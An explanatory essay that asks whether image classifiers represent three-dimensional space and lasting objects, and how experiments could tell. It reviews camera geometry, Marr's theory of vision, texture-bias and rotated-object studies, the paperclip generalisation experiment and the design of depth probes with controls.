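# Do image classifiers represent three-dimensional space and lasting objects, and how could one tell?

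## What would it mean for a classifier to represent space or a lasting object?

An image classifier is a neural network that learns from a large collection of correctly labeled photographs to assign a category label, such as "teapot" or "tabby cat", to a still photograph. The labels don't specify how far away the teapot was or what its back looked like, and nothing in the collection shows that the cat still exists after it walks behind a sofa. Researchers in computer vision and psychology ask whether a network might learn such things anyway, as a by-product of learning to name what is in a picture. For three-dimensional (3D) space, they ask whether the network's internal activity encodes the distances and shapes of the things in front of the camera. They also ask about object permanence, the psychologists' term for representing that an object still exists, and where it is, while it is completely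 out of sight.

In *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Callum McDougall (2021) briefly and confidently claimed that image classifiers do not represent three-dimensional space. He wrote that people looking at a flat image fill in the gaps and "create a 3D model of it in our heads", whereas the classifiers of the time "just take a snapshot". He wrote the essay during a mentorship programme for AI safety research and published it on LessWrong, a forum where many people in that field post.

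McDougall's evidence is texture bias, the finding that a common kind of classifier relies more on surface texture than on shape when it chooses a label. He attributes this largely to the input. Classifiers receive unconnected still images, whereas human ancestors saw moving ones, and to survive a leaping tiger they had to notice a large orange shape approaching rather than study its fur. He also blames the architecture, and he expects networks trained on video to do better on shape. He argues for these claims but reports no measurement of depth inside any network. Texture bias can't substitute for that measurement, because training rewards correct labels however the network reaches them. A network could estimate depth fairly well in its inner layers and still choose its labels by texture.

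The remark about 3D models was an aside in an essay on whether neural networks form the same concepts as people. The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, holds that they largely should. An abstraction here is a small summary of a complicated thing that still supports good predictions. For example, a gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what it will do to the next gear. The hypothesis is that such summaries exist, that people think in them, and that very different learning systems will converge on them. If so, it would be easier to understand what an AI system has learned and to direct it toward the things people care about. Texture bias looked like a counterexample, and McDougall's answer was that classifiers lack the kind of data from which people learned about shape. Solid objects in 3D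 space are among the best candidates for a natural abstraction, so whether a classifier represents them is a fair test case. The wider evidence on convergence is mixed. Erik, Leon and Lawrence (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, cite convolutional networks that develop similar internal circuits, but also experiments in which networks with the same architecture and the same order of training data ended up with different representations. A result about one classifier therefore may not hold for another.

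### How a classifier turns pixels into a label

A typical classifier takes in a photograph as 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each pixel of a 224 by 224 image. These numbers pass through a series of layers, each made of many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. A common function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The units' outputs are called the layer's activations, or features, and they form the input to the next layer. The last layer produces one score per category, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

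Training sets the weights, which start out random. For each photograph, the training procedure computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right label. If the right label is "teapot" and the network gave it a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. The procedure, called gradient descent, uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, then moves each weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this many times over the whole collection of photographs. The best-known collection is ImageNet. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023) describes the annual ImageNet competition, in which teams used more than a million photographs to train models to sort pictures into a thousand categories. It reports that 29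 of the 38 teams scored above 95% in 2017, the competition's last year.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives the standard account of what an ideal classifier would learn from this procedure. If all wrong labels are penalised equally, it picks the label y for which P(Y = y | X) is largest, that is, the most probable label given the pixels X. Depth does not appear in that expression. A network would come to represent depth only if depth helped it to estimate the label, or if depth was tied to something else that did. An estimate of distance would help to separate a toy car from a real one, since it turns size in the image into size in the world. But a teapot has the same label at any distance, so training also favours discarding distance somewhere between the pixels and the label.

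Two designs account for most classifiers. In a convolutional network, each unit receives input from a small window, say three by three positions. Units at different positions share the same weights, so a detector for vertical edges works everywhere in the image. The region that can influence a unit grows with depth. It is five pixels wide after two such layers and seven after three, and it grows much faster when the network also includes steps that shrink the grid. A vision transformer (ViT) first cuts the image into patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the image above yields 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), adds a code for the patch's position, and updates all the vectors layer by layer through attention, which lets every patch take in information from every other patch, in proportions that depend on what the patches contain.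 Opposite corners of the image can therefore interact in the first layer, while in a convolutional network they can interact only in later layers. This could matter for 3D space because some depth cues, such as converging parallel lines, run across most of an image. For most of their layers, both designs keep a grid of activations that corresponds roughly to regions of the image, so an experimenter can pick a location and test what information the activations there carry about the surface at that spot.

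### Why a photograph leaves depth open

A camera discards distance in a way that simple geometry makes exact. In an ideal pinhole camera, light from each visible point travels in a straight line through the pinhole and on to the image plane. Suppose a point lies a distance X to the side of the camera's axis and a distance Z in front of the pinhole, and let f be the distance between the pinhole and the image plane. The point's image then falls at a distance x from the centre, where

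x = fX/Z

and the same rule holds for height. The photograph records x, and the camera's maker can supply f. That leaves one equation with two unknowns. Whatever depth Z one cares to propose, the sideways position X = xZ/f will fit it.

Suppose a camera with f = 50 mm photographs a car 1.8 m wide from 9 m directly behind it. The car's image is 50 × 1.8/9 = 10 mm wide. A one-tenth scale model, 0.18 m wide and 0.9 m away, also gives an image 50 × 0.18/0.9 = 10 mm wide. If the street, trees and lighting are reproduced at the same scale, every other point matches too, and the two photographs are identical. (This assumes a pinhole camera, since a real lens would blur the two scenes differently.) A classifier is a fixed function of the pixels, so it computes the same activations for both photographs, however it was trained. The two scenes do have the same relative depths, since a tree twice as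 far away as the car is twice as far away in both. But a large flat print of the street, placed squarely in front of the camera, can give the same image with everything at a single depth.

Perfect miniatures and well-placed posters are rare, however. In ordinary photographs, cars are roughly the usual size for cars, texture looks finer as surfaces recede, and near things cover far ones. A system that has learned such regularities can make good guesses about depth from a single picture, as a person with one eye shut and a still head has to do. It is therefore reasonable to ask only whether a classifier contains the kind of depth estimate that these regularities support, not whether it recovers the true depth of a scene.

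A second view distinguishes the real car from the model. If the camera moves sideways by a distance b, the image of a stationary point shifts by fb/Z, so near points shift more than far ones. For a step of 9 cm, the back of the real car shifts by 50 × 0.09/9 = 0.5 mm in the image and the back of the model by 5 mm. People get this information constantly, from having two eyes and from moving about, but a network trained on unrelated stills never does. McDougall's argument about snapshots is right that classifiers lack the input that would correct a wrong guess about depth, but this does not show that they make no guess.

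### What people represent is also in dispute

People clearly perceive a solid world, which is the human half of McDougall's comparison, but vision scientists disagree about what form the perception of shape takes inside the head. Their disagreement affects what one should look for in a network.

The best-known account is David Marr's. *Representing Visual Information* (Marr, 1977) describes vision as the construction of a series of descriptions from an image. The first, the primal sketch, records changes in brightness and the edges and blobs they form. The second, the 2½-D sketch, maps the depth and orientation of visible surfaces relative to the viewer, and marks where these change abruptly. Theெthird, the 3-D model, describes a shape in terms of the object's own parts and axes. If a mug turns by thirty degrees, depth and orientation change at nearly every point of the 2½-D sketch, but the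 3-D description "a cylinder with a handle on one side" remains true. In Marr and Nishihara's account of shape recognition, recognition runs from the general to the specific, and a partial match feeds back into the analysis of the image. Knowing roughly what an object is thus helps to extract more from the image, so on their account naming an object and working out its shape assist each other.

An experiment by Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler made psychologists take internal representations seriously. They showed people pairs of drawings of block-like objects and asked whether the two were the same object in different positions. Marr (1982) reports that response time increased linearly with the three-dimensional angle between the two, as if people were mentally rotating one object until it matched the other. Marr called this interpretation controversial. The result fits the rotation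 of a 3D model, but it would also fit people stepping from one remembered view to the neighbouring one until they reached the view in the other drawing.

That second possibility is close to the theory in *The internal representation of solid shape with respect to vision* (Koenderink and van Doorn, 1979), which proposes that the internal representation of a solid shape is an organised set of its views. Later researchers in computer vision call this structure an aspect graph. *Aspect Graphs for Visual Recognition of Three-Dimensional Objects* defines it as containing every stable arrangement of visible contours that an object can present (its aspects) and the transitions between them (visual events), ignoring shadows, markings and texture. For example, if the six faces of a cube are extended into endless planes, they divide the space around it into 26 regions. A viewer sees one face from six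 of the regions, two faces from twelve and three from eight. Moving within a region stretches and squeezes the picture without changing its layout, while crossing a plane makes a face appear or vanish. Someone who has all 26 aspects and knows which leads to which can predict what any movement will reveal, even though the graph contains no three-dimensional model of the cube.

If human shape perception works like this, then a classifier that stored many views of each object would differ from people in how it linked those views, not in lacking a solid model. ImageNet shows mugs from all sides, but in unrelated photographs of different mugs. The shared label "mug" groups these views but doesn't put them in order, and nothing else in the training shows which view follows which when the camera moves.

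More recently, Todd and Petrov (2022) reviewed the candidate data structures for shape and concluded that shape is better understood as a collection of many attributes, some of which people perceive more readily than others, and that there may be no single satisfactory definition. On that view, the question of whether a person or a network "has" 3D shape is too coarse, because either might represent accurately which of two surfaces is nearer but represent poorly how sharply a surface curves.

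### Four claims about 3D space

McDougall's sentence about 3D models can mean several things, and an experiment that supports one meaning may not support the others. It helps to order them from least to most demanding.

1. Readout. From the network's activations alone, an experimenter can estimate 3D properties of the scene. The usual ones are depth, meaning the distance from the camera to the surface seen at a point of the image, and the surface normal, meaning the direction in which the surface faces at that point.
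2. Surface map. The activations jointly specify the depth and orientation of the visible surfaces across the image, as seen from the camera's position. This is Marr's 2½-D sketch.
3. Viewpoint consistency. The same physical point or shape produces activations that are alike, or that differ in a predictable way, when the camera looks from somewhere else. Marr's 3-D model would satisfy this, and so would a properly linked set of views.
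4. Use. The network relies on the 3D information to choose a label, so that altering the information inside the network alters the label.

The readout claim is weak because the pixels already contain cues to depth. A powerful enough probe could estimate depth from the raw photograph without the classifier, so success at reading depth from the activations might reflect the power of the probe. The use claim is the one that bears on McDougall's texture argument, which is about how the classifier arrives at labels. His phrase "3D model" sounds more like viewpoint consistency. He could be wrong about readout and still be right about use and viewpoint consistency.

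A network can also reach one rung without reaching those below it, so each claim needs its own experiment. A network might use a crude near-or-far signal to choose between "toy" and "car" without having a surface map. It might also produce similar activations for a mug from every side because it has learned what mugs look like, yet represent no depth at all.

By Freiesleben's definition, part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active when the input contains an instance of the concept, and if removing or manipulating that part removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. For 3D space, the first condition is close to readout, and the second is a form of use. By this standard, a network does not represent depth if an experimenter can read out depth information from it but that information has no effect on the label. Some researchers use the word "represent" more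 loosely. Freiesleben also finds little support for the idea that networks keep human concepts in single units. Failing to find a single "depth unit" would therefore be weak evidence that a network doesn't represent depth, since depth could be spread over the joint activity of hundreds of units.

### Objects out of sight

Object permanence does not fit on the ladder, because it involves time. Someone who watches a child put a ball into a box and close the lid still represents the ball afterwards, based on what they saw earlier. A photograph of the closed box can be identical whether or not the ball is inside, and a network that receives only the photograph must then compute the same activations in both cases. Showing an ordinary classifier the earlier photographs first would not help, because it carries nothing over from one image to the next. It therefore cannot keep track of a hidden object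 in the strict sense, which requires a network that takes in a sequence or has some form of memory.

A classifier could still have a related ability that requires only a single image. Psychologists call it amodal completion, which means representing the hidden part of a partly covered object. People who look at a cat behind a picket fence perceive one cat, with fur that continues behind the slats, rather than a row of furry strips. The visible parts supply the evidence, so no memory of an earlier moment is necessary. Both abilities concern things that the eye does not currently receive, but a network could complete half-covered cats very well without representing a cat that has left the scene.

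Psychologists also disagree about when humans acquire object permanence, though no one doubts that adults have it. Jean Piaget, who first studied it in infants, tested whether they would search for a toy after he covered it. He concluded that the ability first emerges at around eight to twelve months and is complete only at about two years. Later experimenters measured how long infants look at possible and impossible events and reported signs of permanence at three and a half months. The question remains open, partly because psychologists disagree about whether a longer look shows that an infant represents the hidden object or only that it has noticed a break in a familiar pattern.

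## Why does a classifier's behaviour leave the question open?

A classifier's observable behaviour is the labels it gives to images. Researchers can easily compare these labels with people's answers, and much of the debate about how classifiers see rests on such comparisons. But networks that work in very different ways can give the same labels, so how well a network's labels match people's answers doesn't show whether it represents 3D space.

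Two networks could learn to recognise mugs in different ways. One, the view network, stores thousands of flat pictures for each category, taken from many sides. It gives a new photograph the label of the stored picture that looks most like it. The other, the shape network, stores no pictures, only an adjustable solid for each category. The solid for mugs is a hollow cylinder with a loop on one side. The network turns and stretches each solid until the solid's projection fits the photograph as closely as possible, then gives the label of the solid that fits best.

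People mostly photograph mugs upright and from slightly above. Suppose a view network has stored such a picture for every ten degrees of turn, while a shape network has stored a cylinder that it can rotate. The view network matches a new photograph taken at 34 degrees to a stored picture only four degrees away. The shape network turns its cylinder by 34 degrees, and both label the photograph "mug". If the body of the mug hides the handle, both may label it "beaker", because the photograph fits a beaker just as well. They would give different answers for a mug photographed from directly below if the view network had no such picture. Training it on a few hundred photographs of the undersides of mugs would remove that difference. An experimenter therefore has to know which views were in the training data to tell the networks apart, and hardly anyone knows this for a collection of hundreds of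 millions of web photographs.

Wrong labels are no easier to interpret, because the last layer can ignore a depth signal that reaches it. It computes the score of each category c as a weighted sum of the activations below it, w_c · h, plus a constant. Let d be the direction in which the activations h move when an object gets farther away. If w_c · d = 0 for every category, then

w_c · (h + td) = w_c · h

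for any t, and no change in the depth signal can alter the label. There is plenty of room for signals of this kind. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers that appears in many of the experiments below, computes 2,048 activations just before its last layer and turns them into 1,000 scores for ImageNet's categories. A thousand sets of weights can cover at most 1,000 independent directions, so at least 1,048 remain in which the activations can vary without affecting any score. Nothing guarantees that depth occupies one of them. But the labels would be the same whether it did or not.

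### Texture and shape

The best-known evidence for texture bias, on which McDougall's argument rests, comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018). They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to make 1,280 images, such as a cat covered in elephant skin, from 16 everyday categories. They gave these to four convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet and to people, who saw each image for 300 milliseconds. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

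Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images followed the shape 81% of the time. This network had the same architecture as before and still learned from unconnected snapshots, the two things McDougall had blamed for the bias. The more likely cause is that texture is nearly sufficient for labelling ordinary photographs. The researchers also tested a network that could examine only 9-by-9-pixel patches and could not use their arrangement. Its top five guesses included the right label for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10% of repainted ones when they trained and tested it on those.

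Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three flaws in the design. The repainting carried over colours and bits of outline along with texture. It covered the background as well as the object, so the texture took up more of the image than the shape did. And the people answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time from normal photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 trained in the traditional way kept 80% of its accuracy after a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. It kept only 28% with a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. With the 6 by 6 grid, people kept 76%, a ResNet-50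 trained with up-to-date methods kept 62%, and ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional design, kept 65%.

These numbers don't fully support the claim in their title. By their own measures, the filter left about half of the fine texture in place, and they had mostly picked photographs that a ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence. The two experiments also measure different things, since a network that can recognise a cat by either its fur or its outline will lose little when one of them is removed, but may still classify by the fur when the two conflict. The finding about local shape is better supported because it agrees with earlier work on silhouettes described in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*. Roughening the outline of a camel silhouette hurt the networks' performance more than rearranging its parts did, while people showed the opposite pattern.

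The shape-bias score may also be an unreliable measure of how well a network grasps shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture from the conflict images, while leaving the objects' shapes intact, raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images did. Some of the improvement from 22% to 81% may therefore reflect less attention to texture rather than a better grasp of shape.

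These experiments don't directly test whether a network represents depth. "Shape" here means contours in the picture, and a flat paper stencil of a cat has all the contours of a cat's outline. A network could therefore classify by shape every time and represent only flat outlines. A texture-biased network, meanwhile, is sensitive to texture, which is one of the cues to depth in a single photograph.

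### Familiar objects in unusual poses

Rotating an object seems a more direct test, because a network that represents a fire truck in three dimensions should recognise one lying on its side. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, took computer models of 30 objects common in traffic and rendered them against a plain background. Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, named the objects correctly in 83% of ordinary views. The researchers then placed each object at random positions and orientations, and for the median object the network was right 3.09% of the time. Tipping an object by as little as eight degrees from a pose the network recognised could change its answer. Across the 30 objects, the network gave 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

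The 3% figure exaggerates the effect of rotation. The random poses also varied the object's distance, and the correct answers clustered among objects close to the camera. A distant truck is small in the image, and a network may miss it for that reason alone. *ObjectNet*, by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, has a similar problem. It used real photographs of objects with random backgrounds, rotations and camera positions. Performance was 40–45% lower than on other test sets, but the drop can't measure the effect of viewpoint by itself because the background changed too.

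Larger networks do considerably better. Amro Abbas and Stéphane Deny compared 37 networks in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) and found that very large ones trained on very large datasets were "quite robust". The best, a version of EfficientNet trained on 300 million photographs, failed on 14.5% of random poses. This is an improvement on the figure from Alcorn and colleagues, but its size is uncertain because the two studies used different set-ups.

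Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, added the comparison with people that earlier studies lacked. They rendered 51 objects upright and in rotated poses, and asked people and networks to choose between the right label and a plausible wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. Both people and networks did well on upright objects. On rotated ones, people with unlimited time scored 98.9%, while the best of five image-only networks, all fine-tuned on ImageNet's categories, scored 70.1%. The researchers had chosen about half of the rotated poses because EfficientNet got them wrong, which biased the comparison against networks. On the other half, the best network scored 82%, against nearly 100% for people. They also tested models trained on both text and images, all from 2024 or earlier. Most of these were also less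 accurate on rotated objects, but Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7% on them.

Gemini's high score doesn't establish that it has a solid model, nor do the other networks' low scores establish that they lack one. A view network would also improve with more views, and a web-sized collection contains many pictures of overturned chairs. Ollikka and colleagues also tested people who saw each image for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and their accuracy on rotated objects fell to near the networks' level. These people could still perceive a solid world, but the researchers suspect they had too little time to apply that ability to an odd view. Their mistakes differed from the networks' mistakes, so the networks probably fail for a different reason, but the result shows that a system can represent 3D space and still do badly on this test.

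Some views show too little of an object for any system to recognise it. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) gives the example of a painting seen from an angle that hides its structure. No knowledge of solid shape would recover the picture, so failing on such a view is not evidence that a classifier lacks 3D understanding.

### The paperclip experiment

Siddiqui, Krueger and Breuel (2023), in *Investigating the Nature of 3D Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with the main difficulty of the mug example by controlling every view that their networks saw. Their objects were up to 10,000 randomly bent wires, which they called paperclips. Each wire was a chain of eight points in space and counted as its own category. A wire hides very little of itself, so turning it changes little besides the geometry of the picture. They trained networks on pictures of the wires turned about a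 vertical axis, then tested them on new angles about that axis. They also tested them on turns about a horizontal axis, which tip the wire towards or away from the camera, and on turns about the camera's line of sight, which rotate the picture clockwise or anticlockwise.

They compared the networks with three accounts of recognition from older work on vision. In pure 2D matching, the system looks up the nearest training picture, as the view network does. In full 3D recognition, it reconstructs the solid object from a few views and can then recognise it from anywhere, as the shape network does. The remaining account, matching by linear combination of views, lies between these, and it depends on a fact of geometry. Suppose the camera is far enough away for perspective to be negligible. Take a point on the wire that lies X to the side of the vertical axis and at depth Z relative to it. When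 the wire turns through an angle θ, that point appears in the picture at

x(θ) = X cos θ + Z sin θ

and its height stays the same. It follows that

x(30°) = 0.577 × [x(0°) + x(60°)]

for every point on the wire, whatever its X and Z. For X = 2 and Z = 1, the two stored positions are 2.00 and 1.87, and the formula gives 2.23, which is correct. A system can thus predict the view at 30 degrees from the views at 0 and 60 without ever working out a depth. The method also reaches beyond the stored views, since x(90°) = 1.155 × x(60°) − 0.577 × x(0°).

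| | New angles between training views | New angles beyond the trained range | Turns about a new axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure 2D matching | Only near a training view | Only near a training view | Only small turns |
| Linear combination of views | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full 3D recognition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Networks in the experiment | Yes, with three or more views | Not unless the range was wide | No |

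The "no" for linear combination in the last column holds for a system that combines sideways positions only with other sideways positions, a qualification Siddiqui and colleagues don't make. If the system can also combine sideways positions with heights, two views are enough to predict how the wire will look when it tips, and its labels would then match those of a system with a full 3D model.

With one or two training views per wire, the networks were accurate near those views and poor elsewhere, as pure 2D matching predicts. With three or more views spaced around the circle, they did much better at the angles in between than matching could explain. The researchers also trained a network on views at −15 and 15 degrees and tested it at 0 and 30. Both test angles are 15 degrees from the nearest training view, so a system that looks up the nearest picture should do equally well at each. The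 network did better at 0, which lies between the two training views.

The networks did not recover the whole object, though. Even with 21 training views between −30 and 30 degrees, they could not recognise the wires outside that range, which counts against linear combination as well as full 3D recognition. After training on 12 views evenly spaced around the vertical axis, they still failed when the wire tipped about the horizontal axis. They also failed when the picture turned in its own plane, like a steering wheel, but this is weak evidence about space because recognising such turns requires no knowledge of depth. Adding pictures turned in this way to the training set improved performance on those turns but not on tipping.

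Another result suggests that the networks learned something more general than a set of pictures for each wire. With training views at only −60, 0 and 60 degrees, raising the number of different wires from 10 to 10,000 greatly improved recognition from behind, at angles where no wire had appeared in training. Siddiqui and colleagues infer that the networks shared knowledge between objects. Mirror images may explain part of the improvement. By the formula above, x(θ + 180°) = −x(θ), so the back view of a wire is almost the mirror image of its front view, and training included randomly mirrored pictures. Mirroring can't explain all of the improvement, though, since the networks trained on only 10 wires had mirrored pictures too.

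The general pattern held when untextured chairs replaced the wires and when the backgrounds were random, and it also held for an older convolutional design and a vision transformer. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that the networks come closest to linear combination of views but don't quite match it. The experiment makes it very unlikely that networks trained this way depend on a complete solid model to label an object. But these networks were trained on isolated wires or chairs, and one trained on photographs of streets and kitchens may have picked up depth cues that a bare wire doesn't offer. The experiment also leaves open whether the networks build something like Marr's 2½-D sketch. Because the sketch is tied to the viewpoint, a network could build an accurate one for every picture, compare it with those stored from training, and still fail on a new axis as these networks did.

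### The dispute over benchmarks

Few behavioural tests separate hypotheses this carefully, and *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his co-authors, argues that the lack of such care has misled the field. Many researchers have called neural networks the best available models of human object recognition because the networks label photographs accurately and predict people's errors and the activity of visual brain areas. Brain-Score, a well-known ranking, combines such predictions into a single number. Some of the underlying experiments varied the pose, size and position of the objects, but the ranking averages over all of these, so a high score doesn't show how well a network recognises a rotated car.

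The critics' deeper objection is that a network can score well for the wrong reason. When experimenters added to each photograph a single pixel whose position gave away the category, networks learned to rely on the pixel, even where people could barely see it. In later work, networks that relied on small patches of added pixels had activations that resembled activity in monkey visual cortex as closely as those of networks trained on ordinary photographs did, so long as the experimenters put the patches in suitable places. Bowers and his co-authors want controlled experiments that change one property of the image to test one hypothesis. In their example about solid shape, people find it easier to tell apart two line drawings that look like a solid in different orientations than two flat-looking drawings that differ by the same lines. In networks trained on ImageNet, the activations for the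 solid-looking pair were no farther apart than those for the flat pair.

The article drew many published replies, which Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues quote and answer in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (a DNN is a deep neural network). James DiCarlo and other defenders of Brain-Score saw no alternative to openly comparing models on shared tests. Tal Golan and colleagues accepted that controlled experiments are valuable but warned that they reflect their designers' assumptions and may miss how hard it is to see in realistic conditions, so they wanted models to account for both kinds of data. Felix Wichmann, who also worked on the texture experiment, wrote with his co-authors that "an explanation without prediction cannot be trusted", and saw no reason why future networks should not overcome the failures. Bradley Love and Robert Mok had little enthusiasm for refuting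 models that everyone already knows are incomplete.

Bowers and colleagues reply that they never proposed abandoning neural networks. They add that natural images contain unintended patterns too, so a large and varied test set is not neutral. They concede, however, that networks trained on ImageNet are sensitive to many "non-accidental" features, such as whether an edge is straight or curved. These features usually stay the same when the viewpoint changes, which makes them useful clues to solid shape. Bowers and colleagues were surprised enough by this finding to replicate it themselves.

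On the narrower question of 3D space, the critics have the stronger argument about method, because averaging over poses discards the comparison one would need. But their conclusions are about whether networks see as people do, and a network could represent depth in a way that no person does. The line-drawing result is limited in a similar way, because it is based on the overall distance between two sets of activations, and a depth signal carried by a small share of the units would hardly change that distance.

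Labels can still rule out a hypothesis when the images are designed to test it, as the comparison between 0 and 30 degrees did for pure 2D matching. The same could be done for the two mug networks. One could train a network on many kinds of object seen from every direction, including from below, but show it mugs only from the side, and then test it on the undersides of mugs. Without the other objects, a failure might mean only that the network had never seen anything from below. If the network recognises the mugs, it isn't simply looking up the nearest stored picture of a mug. If it fails on mugs but recognises new examples of the other objects from below, it isn't choosing labels by fitting a complete solid mug to the image.

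## How does a probing experiment work, and what can its result show?

A depth signal that a classifier's last layer does not use has no effect on the labels, but an experimenter can still look for it in the activations, usually with a probe. A probe is a small model that predicts some property of the scene, such as depth, from a trained network's activations. The experimenter trains only the probe and leaves the network's weights frozen. El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) explain in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* that training the network further would make the result ambiguous. If the network then estimated depth well, it might have represented depth all along, or its original weights might only have been a good starting point for learning to do so.

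### Fitting a probe to depth

The experimenter first needs photographs with known depth. NYU Depth V2, a widely used collection, shows indoor scenes recorded with a Microsoft Kinect, a camera that measures distance as well as colour. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, used it to probe a vision transformer trained only to classify images. At each layer, this network computes a vector h of 768 numbers for each of a photograph's 196 patches. Sanghavi paired each h with the average measured depth d of its patch, so 675 training photographs gave 132,300 pairs per layer. A linear probe estimates the depth of a patch as

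w·h + b

where w is a list of 768 weights and b is a constant. The same w and b serve every patch of every photograph, so the probe has only 769 adjustable numbers. Fitting it means choosing the w and b that minimise the average squared error over the N training patches:

(1/N) Σᵢ (w·hᵢ + b − dᵢ)²

Sanghavi also penalised large weights slightly, and stopped training when the error on 120 other photographs no longer fell. The final score came from another 654 photographs. Dividing the data by photograph rather than by patch matters because neighbouring patches of a wall have similar activations and depths, so a probe trained on one patch could predict the depth of the other by memorising the first.

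Here is an example with invented numbers and only two activations per patch. The training set has four patches.

| Patch | h₁ | h₂ | Measured depth | Probe's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2.1 m | 2.0 m |
| B | 1 | 0 | 3.9 m | 4.0 m |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.9 m | 1.0 m |
| D | 1 | 1 | 3.1 m | 3.0 m |

The best fit is w = (2, −1) and b = 2. Each estimate is then off by 0.1 m, and no other weights give a lower average squared error. We can test the probe on two patches from a new photograph. One has h = (2, 1) and a true depth of 4.6 m, and the probe estimates 2×2 − 1×1 + 2 = 5.0 m. The other has h = (0, 0.5) and a true depth of 1.3 m, and the probe estimates 1.5 m. The average error is 0.3 m, compared with 1.65 m for always guessing 2.5 m, the average depth in the training set.

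### What the pixels already contain

Beating a constant guess shows that the activations contain some information about depth, but this is hardly news, because the photograph contained it already. Information theory makes the point exact. The mutual information I(D; X) is the amount by which knowing the pixels X reduces one's uncertainty about the depth D. A classifier computes its activations H from the pixels and nothing else, and it follows that

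I(D; H) ≤ I(D; X)

The network can lose information about depth but can't add any. (The vector for a single patch may still carry more information than that patch's own pixels, since the layers bring in information from the rest of the image.)

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applies this inequality to BERT, a language model. If no two sentences give BERT identical activations, as the paper assumes, then its activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of language rather than of BERT. Similarly, a perfect depth probe would measure how much photographs reveal about depth, and it would score about equally well on any network that preserves most of the image, trained or not.

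Probing is informative because real probes are imperfect, so their scores depend on how easily they can extract depth from the activations. An experimenter must compare scores to find out whether training made this easier.

### Other ways to predict depth

The most important comparison is with an untrained network of the same design, whose weights are still random. Probes on such a network can be surprisingly accurate. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained linear probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, another language model. The probe on ELMo's first layer was right 97.2% of the time. When they replaced the layers that combine a word with its context with untrained ones, the probe was still right 96.3% of the time. Without this comparison, the 97.2% would have looked like strong evidence that those layers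 had learned grammar.

Sanghavi ran this control for depth. The probe on the untrained transformer had an average error of about 1.1 m, which was better than a constant guess. Sanghavi attributes this to position. In photographs of rooms, the bottom of the picture tends to be nearer than the top, and even random layers pass on the transformer's position code for each patch. A direct test, which Sanghavi didn't run, would be to ignore the photograph and predict, for each of the 196 positions, the average training depth there. El Banani and colleagues suspected a similar shortcut because some of their probes' depth maps seemed to capture little more than "floor pixels are close".

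A probe on raw pixels shows what the layers add. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours consists of 768 numbers, so a linear probe on the pixels has exactly as many weights as one on this transformer's activations. Sanghavi's probe on the input layer comes close to this control. At that layer h = Ex + p, where x holds the patch's pixels, E is a fixed matrix and p is the position code. The probe's estimate is therefore

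w·h + b = (Eᵀw)·x + w·p + b

which is a weighted sum of the patch's pixels plus an amount that depends only on its position. It had an average error of 1.13 m, about the same as the untrained network. This control is too weak for a probe that combines many patches, because such a probe could pick up perspective by itself. A fairer comparison for a probe of that kind is a model of the same size that learns from the whole photograph and the same depth measurements, without the classifier.

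The class label can also predict depth. People photograph cups from arm's length and beds from across the room, so recognising a cup narrows down its distance. El Banani and colleagues give the class label as an example of a representation with no 3D awareness. To test whether category alone explains a probe's success, one can try to predict depth from just the network's category scores. If the features do no better than these scores, they may not distinguish a near cup from a far one. When El Banani and colleagues probed single objects, they rescaled the depths so that each object's nearest point was at 0 and its farthest at 1, because with depths in metres, models tended to predict an object's average distance and miss its shape.

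Position and label together may predict depth better than either does alone, so it isn't enough for a probe to beat each one separately. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a language model saw test questions during training, requires a comparison with the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences. For depth, the equivalent would be a single model that receives the position, the label and the patch's own pixels.

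El Banani and colleagues compared 26 trained networks, and the same kind of probe did far better on some than on others. The probe's own power can't explain those differences. But their tables include no untrained network, so one can't tell how much training contributed to even the best scores.

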